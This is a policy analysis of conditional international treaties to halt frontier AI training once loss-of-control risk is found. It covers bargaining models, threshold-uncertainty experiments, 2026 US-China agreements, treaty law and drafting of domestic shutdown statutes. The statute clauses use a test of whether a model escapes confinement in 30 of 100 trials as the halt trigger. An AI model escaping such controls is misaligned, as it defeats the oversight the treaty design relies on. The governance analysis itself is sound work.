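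Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small, and doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI. If he is right, a halt that starts as an emergency measure would last as long as the hardwired pause, and the weak points in verification would matter more each year.

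Resuming in stages would limit the damage if lifting the halt proved to be a mistake. The authority could first allow small safety experiments, perhaps in what the Mint article calls "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers use training chips openly. It could then permit one large run under full-time inspection, and restore normal training only after that run passed its tests. Each stage should have its own compute limit, or the chips and algorithms that accumulated during the halt would all come into use at once.

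The vote to lift the halt raises the same difficulty as the vote to impose it, with the incentives reversed. The developer's home institute will want to lift the halt early, while a country that is behind may find fault with every safety case. If the home institute had no vote and three of the other four had to agree, neither it nor a rival could decide alone. Without that agreement the halt would continue, as it does in the pollock fishery. An institute that rejects a safety case should have to name the test the model failed and let the others repeat it.

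## Whether a conditional obligation is easier to sign

The Observatory hopes that governments unwilling to halt training today would agree to halt later if loss-of-control risk is found. One argument for this is that governments that disagree about the danger can sign now and let later evidence settle the disagreement. A government that thinks the danger is unlikely also thinks it will probably never have to halt.

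Business negotiators call this kind of deal a *contingent contract*. When the buyer and seller of a company disagree about its future sales, the buyer can pay a moderate price now and more later if sales reach a set figure. The seller expects to get the extra payment and the buyer expects never to make it, so both like the deal.

### The bet in numbers

Suppose a halt costs a country 100 and, if the danger is real, averts a loss of 500. Arden's government puts the probability that the danger is real at 5%, and Belmar's puts it at 60%.

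Arden expects an immediate halt to avert a loss of 0.05 × 500 = 25 at a cost of 100, so it refuses. A conditional treaty with a perfect trigger averts the same expected loss, but Arden halts only in the 5% of cases where the danger is real. Its expected cost is 0.05 × 100 = 5, so it signs. Belmar expects either treaty to avert a loss of 300, at a cost of 100 for the immediate halt and 60 for the conditional one, so it accepts both.

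Real triggers also fire when there is no danger. If the probability of such a false alarm is *f*, Arden's expected cost is

0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × *f* × 100 = 5 + 95*f*.

This reaches 25 when *f* is 20/95, or about 21%. Above that rate, Arden rejects the treaty. The table shows the expected net gain from each kind of treaty, assuming that the trigger never misses a real danger.

| Probability of danger | Immediate halt | Perfect trigger | 10% false alarms | 30% false alarms |
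|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −95 | +4 | −6 | −26 |
| 5% (Arden) | −75 | +20 | +11 | −9 |
| 20% | 0 | +80 | +72 | +56 |
| 60% (Belmar) | +200 | +240 | +236 | +228 |

Belmar worries about missed dangers and hardly cares about false alarms. If the trigger misses more than one in six real dangers, Belmar would prefer the ban, though it would still choose the conditional treaty over no treaty.

Arden's limit of 21% applies to the whole life of the treaty. The test in the earlier examples wrongly flags 5% of safe models. If the institutes used it on one new model a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 19% after four years and 23% after five. Arden might therefore sign a four-year treaty but not a five-year one.

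The duties that apply from the first day also count against signing. If inspections and chip registers cost Arden 10 whether or not a halt comes, the highest false-alarm rate it can accept falls to about 11%. If they cost 20, Arden gains nothing by signing, even with a perfect trigger. A sceptical government is therefore most likely to object to the preparation that makes a halt credible.

At a false-alarm rate of 21%, an alarm would raise Arden's estimate of the danger from 5% to 20%, the level at which a halt becomes worthwhile. So Arden should sign only if an alarm would make it want a halt anyway. The treaty is still useful because Arden can't halt its rivals by itself. Signing early secures their promise to stop, so nobody has to negotiate one in the weeks after an alarm. Because its rivals would stop too, the treaty differs from an ordinary bet, where one side gains what the other loses.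 If Arden turns out to be wrong about the danger, it also benefits from the halt.

### Later costs, an unknown leader and new information

Politicians may also sign because any halt would come later. A government that discounts a distant halt should also discount the distant danger, which weakens this reason. But a leader who expects to be out of office by then can take credit for the treaty now and leave the halt to a successor. Other governments can foresee this, which makes the promise less valuable to them. *Re-election and Renegotiation*, by Buisseret and Bernhardt, models negotiations in which one government may lose the next election, and cites the Paris climate agreement and the Iran deal as cases where a successor might not honour what a predecessor signed.

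A better reason is that nobody knows which country will be ahead when a halt is triggered. Suppose the leading country would lose 160 from a halt and the follower would lose 40. Arden leads today, so it would lose 160 from an immediate halt. If it thinks it is equally likely to be ahead or behind when a later halt comes, its expected loss is only 100. But if Arden is 90% sure of keeping its lead, its expected loss is 148, and the uncertainty makes signing only slightly easier.

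It may be harder to agree on a conditional halt when the lead is predictably changing hands than when it is stable. Tingley, who studies bargaining under such shifts, finds that when an actor is likely to lose bargaining strength, caring more about the future gives it more reason to choose a wasteful conflict. The rising side can't credibly promise not to use its future strength. A state that expected its rival to pull ahead before the halt was triggered might therefore want an immediate halt or no treaty at all.

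The third reason is the value of waiting for information. In the example, a perfect trigger is worth 40 more to Belmar than an immediate halt, because Belmar avoids a loss of 100 in the 40% of cases where there is no danger. Belmar gains this only if the evidence arrives before the danger. If abilities jump between two tests, as they did in the invented 100-day run, waiting has no benefit and may lead to catastrophe.

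### Treaties with an end date or a way out

States often deal with uncertainty by limiting how long they are bound. In a random sample of treaties described in Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law*, the typical agreement has a fixed duration. Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones do.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) argues that states may refuse to commit at all if they expect later events to change what they gain. An end date protects them from being stuck with a bad deal. States use end dates more when they face more uncertainty and are more averse to risk, and less when limiting an agreement's duration has larger drawbacks.

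The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, initially ran for 25 years from its entry into force, after which the parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) argues that this kind of arrangement lets states learn how an agreement works before they commit for longer. But it is less useful when results vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the agreement.

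It would be hard to tell how well an AI treaty was working. If five years passed without an alarm, the trigger might be working well, the models might be safe, or the tests might be missing the danger. The parties could begin renegotiating having learned very little. They would learn more from records of near misses, and from giving the institutes a model with a known dangerous ability to see whether they detect it.

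An end date might also persuade a state to hold on until the treaty expires, so the clause would have to separate the treaty's life from that of a halt:

> This treaty lasts six years. In the fifth year, the parties review the trigger against all test results and incidents so far. A halt that has begun continues under its own release condition even if the treaty expires.

An *escape clause*, which lets a state suspend its obligations for a while, can also make a treaty easier to accept. Rosendorff and Milner (2001) find in *The optimal design of international trade institutions* that such clauses make trade agreements easier to reach and more durable. A government under unexpected political pressure can temporarily raise a trade barrier, take a penalty agreed in advance, and stay in the agreement. The penalty has to be high enough to discourage routine use of the clause but low enough that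 a government would accept it in an emergency.

An escape clause suspends a duty that is normally active, while the trigger in a conditional treaty activates a duty that is normally dormant. Negotiators could use both, but an escape from the halt itself would be dangerous. A country can lower a tariff after raising it for a year, but it may not be able to undo the result of training for a year after a finding of loss-of-control risk. An escape clause is better suited to everyday duties. For example, it could let a state postpone an inspection of a military site if the state accepts two inspections later.

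### Hard bargaining over a long future

Research on flexible treaties is encouraging about conditional treaties, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives a reason to expect difficulty in negotiating them. Many theorists had argued that states cooperate more easily when they care about the future, because each can punish the other's cheating later. Fearon accepts this, but adds that states first have to agree on terms. If an agreement will last for decades, a state can gain by holding out a long time for slightly better terms.

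In his model, two states choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each prefers a different one. Going without a deal costs both of them, and the wait ends when one gives in. In the version where neither knows how much the wait costs the other, the expected delay is

(ln 8 − 1)/*r*, or about 1.08/*r*,

where *r* is the rate at which they discount the future each year. Governments that discount by 50% a year would take about two years to agree. At 10%, they would take almost eleven. These figures describe one solution of a very simple model, and others bring quicker agreement. If states can offer compromises between the two deals, the theory no longer gives a clear answer.

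Fearon's main case is the arms race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union rejected inspections on its territory, which made a serious deal hard to enforce. American leaders also thought they could outlast the Soviets. In June 1955 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". An American official who expects export controls to keep China short of advanced chips could make the same argument about AI. According to Rediff (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the November summit that the United States would keep restricting sales of these chips.

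Making the duty dormant doesn't solve this problem. If Arden thinks a halt has a 5% chance of happening, better terms and an earlier treaty are both worth a twentieth as much to it as they would be if a halt were certain. In Fearon's model, the incentive to hold out depends on how much a party loses without an agreement, relative to the value of the terms in dispute. A fixed duration should help, because the model predicts faster agreement when there is less time to enjoy the gains. A real deadline can also help. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made their main concessions in May 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate ran out. But in the next big trade dispute Fearon describes, over farm subsidies, the parties let such deadlines pass.

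Belief in imminent danger would also push states to agree sooner, but it would push some harder than others. Fearon finds that the state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer and tends to get its way. In these talks, that would be Arden, the sceptic, which wants a treaty far less than Belmar does. Arden would therefore probably get to write most of the trigger.

### Moving the quarrel to the trigger

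Governments that disagree about the danger will also disagree about which evidence should count. A critic can fairly say that the conditional treaty only moves their quarrel from the halt to the wording of the trigger. Suppose Arden and Belmar can choose from three triggers:

| Option | Real dangers caught | False alarms | Net gain for Arden (5%) | Net gain for Belmar (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
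| Strict trigger | 60% | 2% | +10 | +143 |
| Middle trigger | 85% | 10% | +8 | +200 |
| Sensitive trigger | 95% | 30% | −10 | +216 |
| Immediate halt | | | −75 | +200 |

Arden likes the strict trigger best and Belmar the sensitive one, so they now disagree about which trigger to use. This disagreement is easier to resolve, because both governments prefer two of the triggers to no treaty, whereas no deal was possible when the only option was an immediate halt. The middle trigger is only slightly worse for Arden than the strict one and much better for Belmar, so Belmar could offer something in return, such as paying for the inspections.

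In the table, Arden and Belmar agree on how often each trigger would be right, but real governments would dispute that too, because no test for loss of control has been checked against an actual case. They might avoid the dispute by using vague wording such as "serious risk", which each could interpret as it liked. That would get the treaty signed, but it would leave the deciding authority to settle the dispute when a halt might be urgent.

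### Easy agreements may require little

States mostly keep their treaties, but Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that many treaties require little more than what states would have done anyway. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it has chosen easy pieces. They call the difference between what a treaty requires and what states would have done without it the *depth of cooperation*, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger punishments because cheating becomes more tempting.

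In one example, two countries have tariffs of 100%. A treaty that cuts these tariffs by 5% can survive if any cheating leads to two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, and even a permanent return to high tariffs can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

By this measure, a conditional treaty is shallow for years and then, once triggered, suddenly very deep. A long list of signatures would be weak evidence that states are ready to halt, since those that expect the trigger never to fire give up almost nothing by signing. Years of perfect compliance before the trigger fires would add no further evidence, because the incentives that determine whether states would halt only start to apply once the halt is due.

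One reply is that a state can be serious about a promise it hopes never to have to keep, just as an insurer holds reserves for fires it hopes will never happen. A state can show that it is serious by opening its data centres to foreign inspectors and passing a shutdown law on the day the treaty enters into force, steps it would not otherwise have taken. If a government agrees to the halt but refuses both steps, it probably signed because it expects the halt never to come.

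### Experiments with an unknown threshold

Even sincere governments face a further problem, since nobody knows how much more capable AI can get before people lose control. In an economics laboratory experiment on a similar situation, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 German students played a game in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

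The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding, and then made their real choices. Ten groups played each version:

| What was uncertain | Chips needed | Average number bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
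| Both | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did no harm, but all 20 groups that were uncertain about the threshold for triggering it suffered the loss. In 16 of them, the loss was certain before the computer drew the threshold, and in the other four it was at least 80% likely.

The students were acting rationally. When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and the others have each bought 15, a player can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range raises the group's chance of reaching it by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, who also gets the usual €0.05, so an expensive chip returns €0.20 for the €1 it costs. The ten players together would gain €2 from that chip, but the buyer alone pays for it.

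Groups still pledged readily. When only the threshold was uncertain, they proposed buying 166 chips on average, pledged 158 and bought 77. When players knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when they didn't, 82% bought fewer. If governments behave similarly, they may willingly sign a treaty against an uncertain danger and then do much less than it requires.

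Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the amount of uncertainty at which cooperation fails. There were 500 students, again in groups of ten, and five versions with the same average threshold:

| Chips needed | Result in ten groups |
|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | Four avoided it for certain; six had at least a 30% chance |
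| 140 to 160 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it for certain; one had a 7% chance |

The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The new finding is that cooperation broke down when the range widened from 10 chips to 20. The model had predicted a breakdown at 15.8 chips, which is the €15 loss divided by the €0.95 net cost of an expensive chip.

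If the threshold is known, nobody has to punish free riders, because the consequences of crossing it are enough to deter them. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* makes this argument for climate treaties, but he told Climate Central that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero, which he considers impossible for the climate. AI researchers seem unlikely to do better, since they don't agree on which combination of abilities would be enough for loss of control.

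But by the same formula, players can tolerate more uncertainty when the disaster is bigger. With a range of 100 to 200, the model predicts that they could sustain cooperation if each stood to lose at least €95, a little over six times the loss in the experiment. Loss of control could be far worse than that relative to the cost of a halt. But a player who gave the loss only a 5% chance of being real would need to face one of €1,900, so cooperation is again most likely to fail because of sceptics. The experiments also didn't test such large losses.

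A conditional treaty would give governments new information partway through, which is closer to the experiment in Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six Australian students and university staff had ten rounds to pay into a common account, without knowing whether they needed $0 or $240 or something in between. Before the sixth round, some groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower. The table gives the share of groups that paid in at least $120, the average threshold:

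| What the group knew | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 from the start | 9 of 10 |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 3 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $84–156 halfway | 4 of 10 |
| Narrowed to $108–132 halfway | 7 of 10 |

A precise warning seems to have helped a lot, while a vague one hardly helped. But each version had only ten groups, so the difference between seven and three could be chance. Only two of the seven groups contributed the $132 that would have made them completely safe.

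These were students playing for small sums, with no inspectors and no binding promises, so the results don't predict what governments would do. They do suggest a weakness that a treaty would need to address. Negotiators can define their trigger exactly, for example as 30 escapes in 100 trials, but they can't know how far it is from the point of real danger. A government that doubts the danger starts at the trigger will be tempted to go slightly past it. The treaty therefore has to set its own penalty for crossing the trigger. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that hadn't joined.

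### What the United States and China have accepted

The 2026 agreements between Trump and Xi Jinping show what the two most important governments would sign. Before their September summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). After the summit, the White House announced a regular dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI and a channel for the two countries to report incidents to each other. But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

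The third result was the understanding on military decisions, which was reached in Shenzhen on 19 November but does not appear in the written statements. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited by Rediff, reported that Xi told Trump more broadly that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control". Xi's remark is close to the aim of a conditional treaty, but it commits neither country to anything.

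| Accepted in 2026 | What it requires | Duty to slow AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue, September | Regular talks about risks and benefits | None |
| Incident channel, September | Alerts about serious incidents, with no published definition | None |
| Military understanding, November | Human involvement in major military decisions | None |

By Downs and colleagues' measure, this is very shallow cooperation, because neither government has to give up anything it clearly wanted to do. It also fits Fearon's expectation that states will settle for vague commitments or talks about talks when they don't think they can enforce a serious deal.

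The incident channel is a small conditional obligation, under which one government has to alert the other if there is a serious incident. The two governments accepted it without publishing a definition of a serious incident, which suggests that they will accept a conditional duty when it requires little of them. That is little evidence that they would accept a conditional duty to stop an industry. If they do define a serious incident, it will be their first shared trigger, and the difficulty of negotiating it would be good evidence of how hard it would be to agree on a trigger for halting frontier training.

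Neither government seems to have proposed a conditional halt, so neither has formally refused one. But the American objection goes beyond the losses a halt would bring. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has also rejected limits of this kind. The betting model leaves out this objection because it assumes that a government cares only about how likely the danger is and what it would lose by halting. A government that objects to any foreign body having a say over its companies may refuse even a trigger that it thinks will never fire.

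The two presidents' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026. The Straits Times reported in November that they would probably hold their fourth meeting of the year there. The United States, the host, has already asked the G20 not to govern AI. Advocates of a conditional treaty can reasonably hope for little more from the summit than a clearer definition of a reportable incident.

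## Ratifying obligations that are not yet active

A government that has signed but not ratified a conditional treaty has promised very little. Its obligations before the halt is triggered depend on how the negotiators postpone the halt. They can do this in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

### Three ways to postpone a halt

In a *dormant-duty treaty*, everything is in force except the halt, which applies only once the trigger is met. In the invented treaty between Arden, Belmar and Corin, for example, inspectors visit data centres for more than a year and a half before anyone has to stop training. The EU's refugee directive has the same structure and was law for two decades before its first use.

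A *standby treaty* doesn't enter into force until the trigger fires. States sign it, ratify it and then wait:

> This treaty enters into force on the day that three of the five named institutes report that the condition in Annex A holds.

This requires even less of states today, which may attract sceptical governments. But no state would have to admit inspectors or share test results until the obligations took effect, so the institutes would need to reach their finding with whatever access the companies chose to give them.

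A *framework convention* can leave the halt to a later agreement, called a protocol. Until states negotiate and ratify that protocol, they have no duty to halt, not even a dormant one. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 and signed its Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but never ratified the protocol. This approach worked much better for ozone, where states adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol, which restricted ozone-depleting chemicals, in 1987.

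Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, favour a framework convention for AI because its obligations can be more or less specific depending on political will and technical certainty. This is reasonable while nobody knows how to define the trigger. To keep the convention from being too vague, they suggest listing the protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one, and settling the verification methods early. States that agreed to such a timetable would still not have promised to halt training.

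### What binds a state before the trigger

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Under Article 24, a treaty enters into force as its text provides. If it has no such provision, all the negotiating states must first consent. Clauses that have to work earlier, such as those on how states join and when the treaty starts, apply as soon as the negotiators adopt the text. The institutes in a standby treaty could therefore make a valid finding before the rest of the treaty was in force.

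Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose", unless it makes clear that it won't join. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided its entry into force is not "unduly delayed".

For a conditional AI treaty, this rules out very little. Large training runs can't defeat the purpose of a treaty that allows them until there is a finding. Building a secret data centre to train through a future halt would probably defeat it, but the other states would have to discover the data centre. The words "unduly delayed" are a problem for a standby treaty, which might not be triggered for fifteen years. A state that wanted to escape its obligations could argue that the delay had released it. The others could reply that a delay the treaty provides for isn't undue, but it would be safer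 to say so in the treaty.

Governments do argue about Article 18. In November 2026, an Iranian diplomat claimed that Trump's remarks in favour of nuclear testing violated the American duty not to undermine the test-ban treaty, which the United States has signed but not ratified (Mehr News Agency, *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*). The claim is weak because Article 18 concerns acts, and the remarks were only talk. An actual nuclear explosion would be a much clearer violation.

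Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows *provisional application*, under which states agree to carry out all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The drafters first called this provisional "entry into force" and later changed the term to "application", according to the United Nations Secretariat's *Procedural History of Article 25 of the Vienna Convention*. A state can normally stop applying the treaty provisionally by telling the other states that it does not intend to join.

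Breaching a treaty that applies only provisionally can be expensive. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because Russia had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally. The signatories of an AI treaty could use Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows provisional application, to start inspections and a chip register while their parliaments debate ratification.

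| Design | What a state owes after signing | What it owes after ratifying, before the trigger | What happens when the trigger fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant-duty treaty | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Once the treaty is in force, all its active duties, such as inspections | The halt begins |
| Standby treaty | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose | Not to defeat the treaty's purpose | The treaty enters into force and the halt begins |
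| Framework convention | Not to defeat the convention's purpose | Once the convention is in force, its general duties, such as reporting | Nothing, unless a protocol requires a halt |

A dormant-duty treaty is the best of these for AI, because it can give the institutes access before they have to make a finding. A standby treaty with provisional inspections would be almost as good, but without them it would be little more than a statement of good intentions.

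### Washington, Beijing, London and Brussels

In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve a treaty, so 34 can defeat it if all 100 vote. The president can instead ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement as ordinary legislation, which is how the country joins most trade agreements. This takes a simple majority in each house, but the Senate's filibuster rule usually lets 41 senators block a final vote. The legislative route is therefore only slightly easier in the Senate, and it also needs the House's approval. Its main advantage is that the same act can give an official the power to stop training runs.

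Presidents also make some agreements alone, as Barack Obama did when the United States joined the Paris climate agreement. This is the fastest route, but it gives officials no new power over private companies, and a later president can withdraw from the agreement just as easily.

Senators asked to approve a treaty obligation that is not yet active might add a condition that Congress must vote again before any halt. They would have a decent argument, since elected representatives should arguably decide whether to stop a major industry. But the United States would then have promised only to consider a halt, and the other parties would have little reason to promise more.

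China's procedure is simpler. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides whether to ratify important treaties. It normally meets every two months. Because it doesn't defy the Communist Party's leaders, ratification depends on what they want. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty on the day it opened for signature in 1996 but still hasn't ratified it.

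The British government must put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. The House of Commons can keep postponing ratification by voting against it, but the House of Lords can't. If neither House objects, the government can ratify without a vote. But ratification doesn't change British law, so ministers would need a separate Act of Parliament to make a company halt frontier training.

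In the EU, the Council would conclude the treaty, usually by a qualified majority of governments, after the European Parliament consented. If the treaty also covered powers that member states have kept, such as national security, all 27 would normally have to ratify it too. Scholefield and colleagues want their treaty to cover military models, which would almost certainly involve the national parliaments. Ratification by every member state can take many years. The EU and Canada have applied most of their trade agreement provisionally since 2017 because national ratifications were slow.

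### Why the shutdown law has to come first

Suppose the treaty is in force, the institutes have made their finding, and Arden has fourteen days to stop all large training runs. Arden has no law that lets an official stop a private company from training a model. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a state can't use gaps in its own law to excuse a breach, so Arden will violate the treaty if training continues, even though the company is breaking no law. If a minister orders the company to stop anyway, it can challenge the order in court and will probably win.

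In 1952, during the Korean War, US President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against him because neither the Constitution nor any statute gave him this power. A president who tried to stop AI training because of a treaty would have a similar problem unless Congress had already passed a law authorizing it. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 probably would not provide that authority.

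Parliaments can move quickly when the danger is obvious. Britain's Coronavirus Act became law within a week of its introduction in March 2020, when people were already dying in hospitals and few doubted that the virus was dangerous. A finding about loss of control, however, could rest on a few confidential tests of an unreleased model, and the model's developer would be disputing them. Legislators would have to judge this evidence in days while facing heavy lobbying, and most would probably ask for more time.

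The domestic law that implements the treaty has to exist before a halt is triggered, and preferably before the treaty enters into force. At a minimum, it should name the official who can order a halt, define the training that must stop, let the official act before a full hearing, and give companies a quick appeal afterwards. It should also settle whether companies receive compensation, because a government that fears an enormous bill could hesitate to order a halt.

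### Can foreign institutes make American law?

Even a good shutdown law raises a constitutional question in the United States if the halt depends on an international body. The closest case concerns methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol banned it in rich countries from 2005, except for "critical uses" agreed on by the parties at their meetings. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses. Up to 7,659 tonnes of this could be newly produced or imported, and the rest had to come from existing stocks.

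The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then permitted the full amounts. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. The parties had also decided that countries should use their stocks before making more, and NRDC believed that American stocks were at least as large as the whole allowance. Congress had ordered EPA to follow the Protocol, so NRDC argued that EPA had to follow the parties' later decisions too.

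The federal appeals court in Washington rejected this in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Randolph, 2006). Judge Randolph wrote that the Protocol contained only an "agreement to agree" about critical uses, and that the decisions reached under it were political commitments. He wrote that if the Senate ratified a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, and diplomats later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think American drivers had to obey it.

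Randolph's deeper worry was that if the parties' decisions bound American courts, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the Senate's approval. A halt that began automatically when foreign institutes voted for it would face the same objection.

The court did not rule out Congress giving such decisions legal force, because it interpreted the statute in a way that avoided the constitutional question. Randolph limited the holding to side agreements made "without congressional action". The court also noted in a footnote that Congress had defined the Protocol to include future "adjustments" by the parties, which take effect without new ratification. Nobody in the case claimed that the decisions on critical uses were adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether that definition was valid.

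In a separate opinion, Judge Harry Edwards stressed that the court had also left open whether the rulings of an international tribunal might bind the United States. The Supreme Court answered much of that question in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). It held that American courts could not enforce a judgment of the International Court of Justice about foreign prisoners on death row unless Congress passed legislation, and that the president could not make the judgment enforceable by himself.

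Older cases are more encouraging, because they allow Congress to pass a law that takes effect only when an official finds that something has happened. A tariff law of 1890 let sugar, coffee and some other goods enter the country duty-free. It also required the president to suspend this exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "unequal and unreasonable". Importers objected that the president was making law. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that Congress had already made the law and the president only determined whether its condition had been met.

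*J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928) went further. An importer of barium dioxide, an industrial chemical, had to pay a duty of six cents a pound instead of four because the president had found that the chemical cost less to produce abroad. Congress had told him to adjust duties to offset such differences. The Court upheld the law because Congress had given him an "intelligible principle" to follow. American courts still use this test and have rarely struck down a law for failing it.

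### A clause that an official could carry out

In *Field* and *Hampton*, an American official made the finding, whereas in the ozone case the decisions came from a meeting of foreign governments. A shutdown law can combine the two. Congress would specify in the statute what must stop and under what condition. The institutes would run the tests and report their finding. An American official would then check whether that condition holds and, if it does, order the halt. That official could be the Under Secretary of Commerce proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

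The official needs little room for judgement, since she could otherwise block a halt by declining to make up her mind. With the escape test from the earlier capability trigger, the law could read:

> Within 48 hours of receiving a finding from the institutes, the Under Secretary shall determine whether the model escaped in at least 30 of the 100 trials described in this Act. If it did, she shall order every developer in the United States to stop training models above 10²⁵ FLOP within ten days. The order stays in force while a court reviews it, and the court shall rule within 30 days.

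The 48 hours and ten days add up to twelve days, within the fourteen the treaty allows. The official checks a number and doesn't have to decide how much risk the country should accept, because Congress has already decided that. A company could still argue that the institutes ran the trials badly, so the official would need the full records and staff who could understand them.

The clause works less well with a trigger based on judgement. If the institutes report that an expert panel puts the risk above 1%, the official can either confirm that the panel voted, which makes her role a formality, or form her own opinion, which lets her overrule the panel. American law doesn't require a number, since courts have accepted a standard as vague as "unequal and unreasonable". But a measurable trigger would make it harder for the official to deny that the trigger had been met, and a court could more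 easily tell if she did.

If she refuses anyway, the word "shall" would allow a court to order her to act, provided someone had the right to sue. The ozone case offers some support for that right, because the court let the environmental group bring its claim. Estimates put each person's lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the pesticide rule at between one in 129,000 and one in 200,000, which meant two to four cases among the group's nearly half a million members. The TIME essay's limit for loss of control is higher, at one in 50,000 a year. But the Supreme Court has since become more sceptical of claims based on statistical harm, and a lawsuit could take longer than the danger allows.

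Congress could reverse the default, so that training becomes illegal on the fourteenth day unless the official publishes a determination that the model did not reach the number. *Currin v. Wallace* (1939) is a partial precedent. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld compulsory tobacco inspections that could begin at a market only if two-thirds of the growers voted for them. But those voters were Americans, and no ruling clearly settles whether a vote by foreign institutes could have the same effect. Requiring the official to act is safer in court, but the reversed default would halt training even if she did nothing.

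The test will also go out of date. Congress could accept the institutes' future revisions in advance, as it did with adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on ozone, or let the official adopt each revision as a regulation. But legislators may be unwilling to accept revisions they have not seen. When Congress wrote the methyl bromide phase-out into law, it tied the schedule to the Protocol as it stood on 21 October 1998 and forbade a stricter one.

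Other countries have less trouble with delegation. The British Parliament could give the institutes' finding direct legal effect. The EU's highest court has objected to agreements that let outside bodies give binding interpretations of EU law, so the Commission would probably also have to issue its own order. In China, a halt would depend mainly on whether the leadership wants training to stop.

### The test ban that never entered into force

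All these preparations could achieve nothing if the treaty never enters into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, has never entered into force.

Its negotiators met in Geneva at the Conference on Disarmament, where decisions need every member's agreement. According to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international federation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons, the talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September. The five major nuclear powers signed it two weeks later.

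The vote bypassed the opponents, but it couldn't change the rule on entry into force. The treaty takes effect only once it has been ratified by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear weapons or the potential to make them, so each of the 44 has a veto. Even if each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%. With only two named states, the chance of both ratifying would be about 90%.

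In 1999 only 48 American senators voted for the treaty, 19 short of two-thirds. Republican opponents argued that it would make the country's weapons harder to modernise and that other countries could cheat undetected, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but never got a vote. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023 to match the American position.

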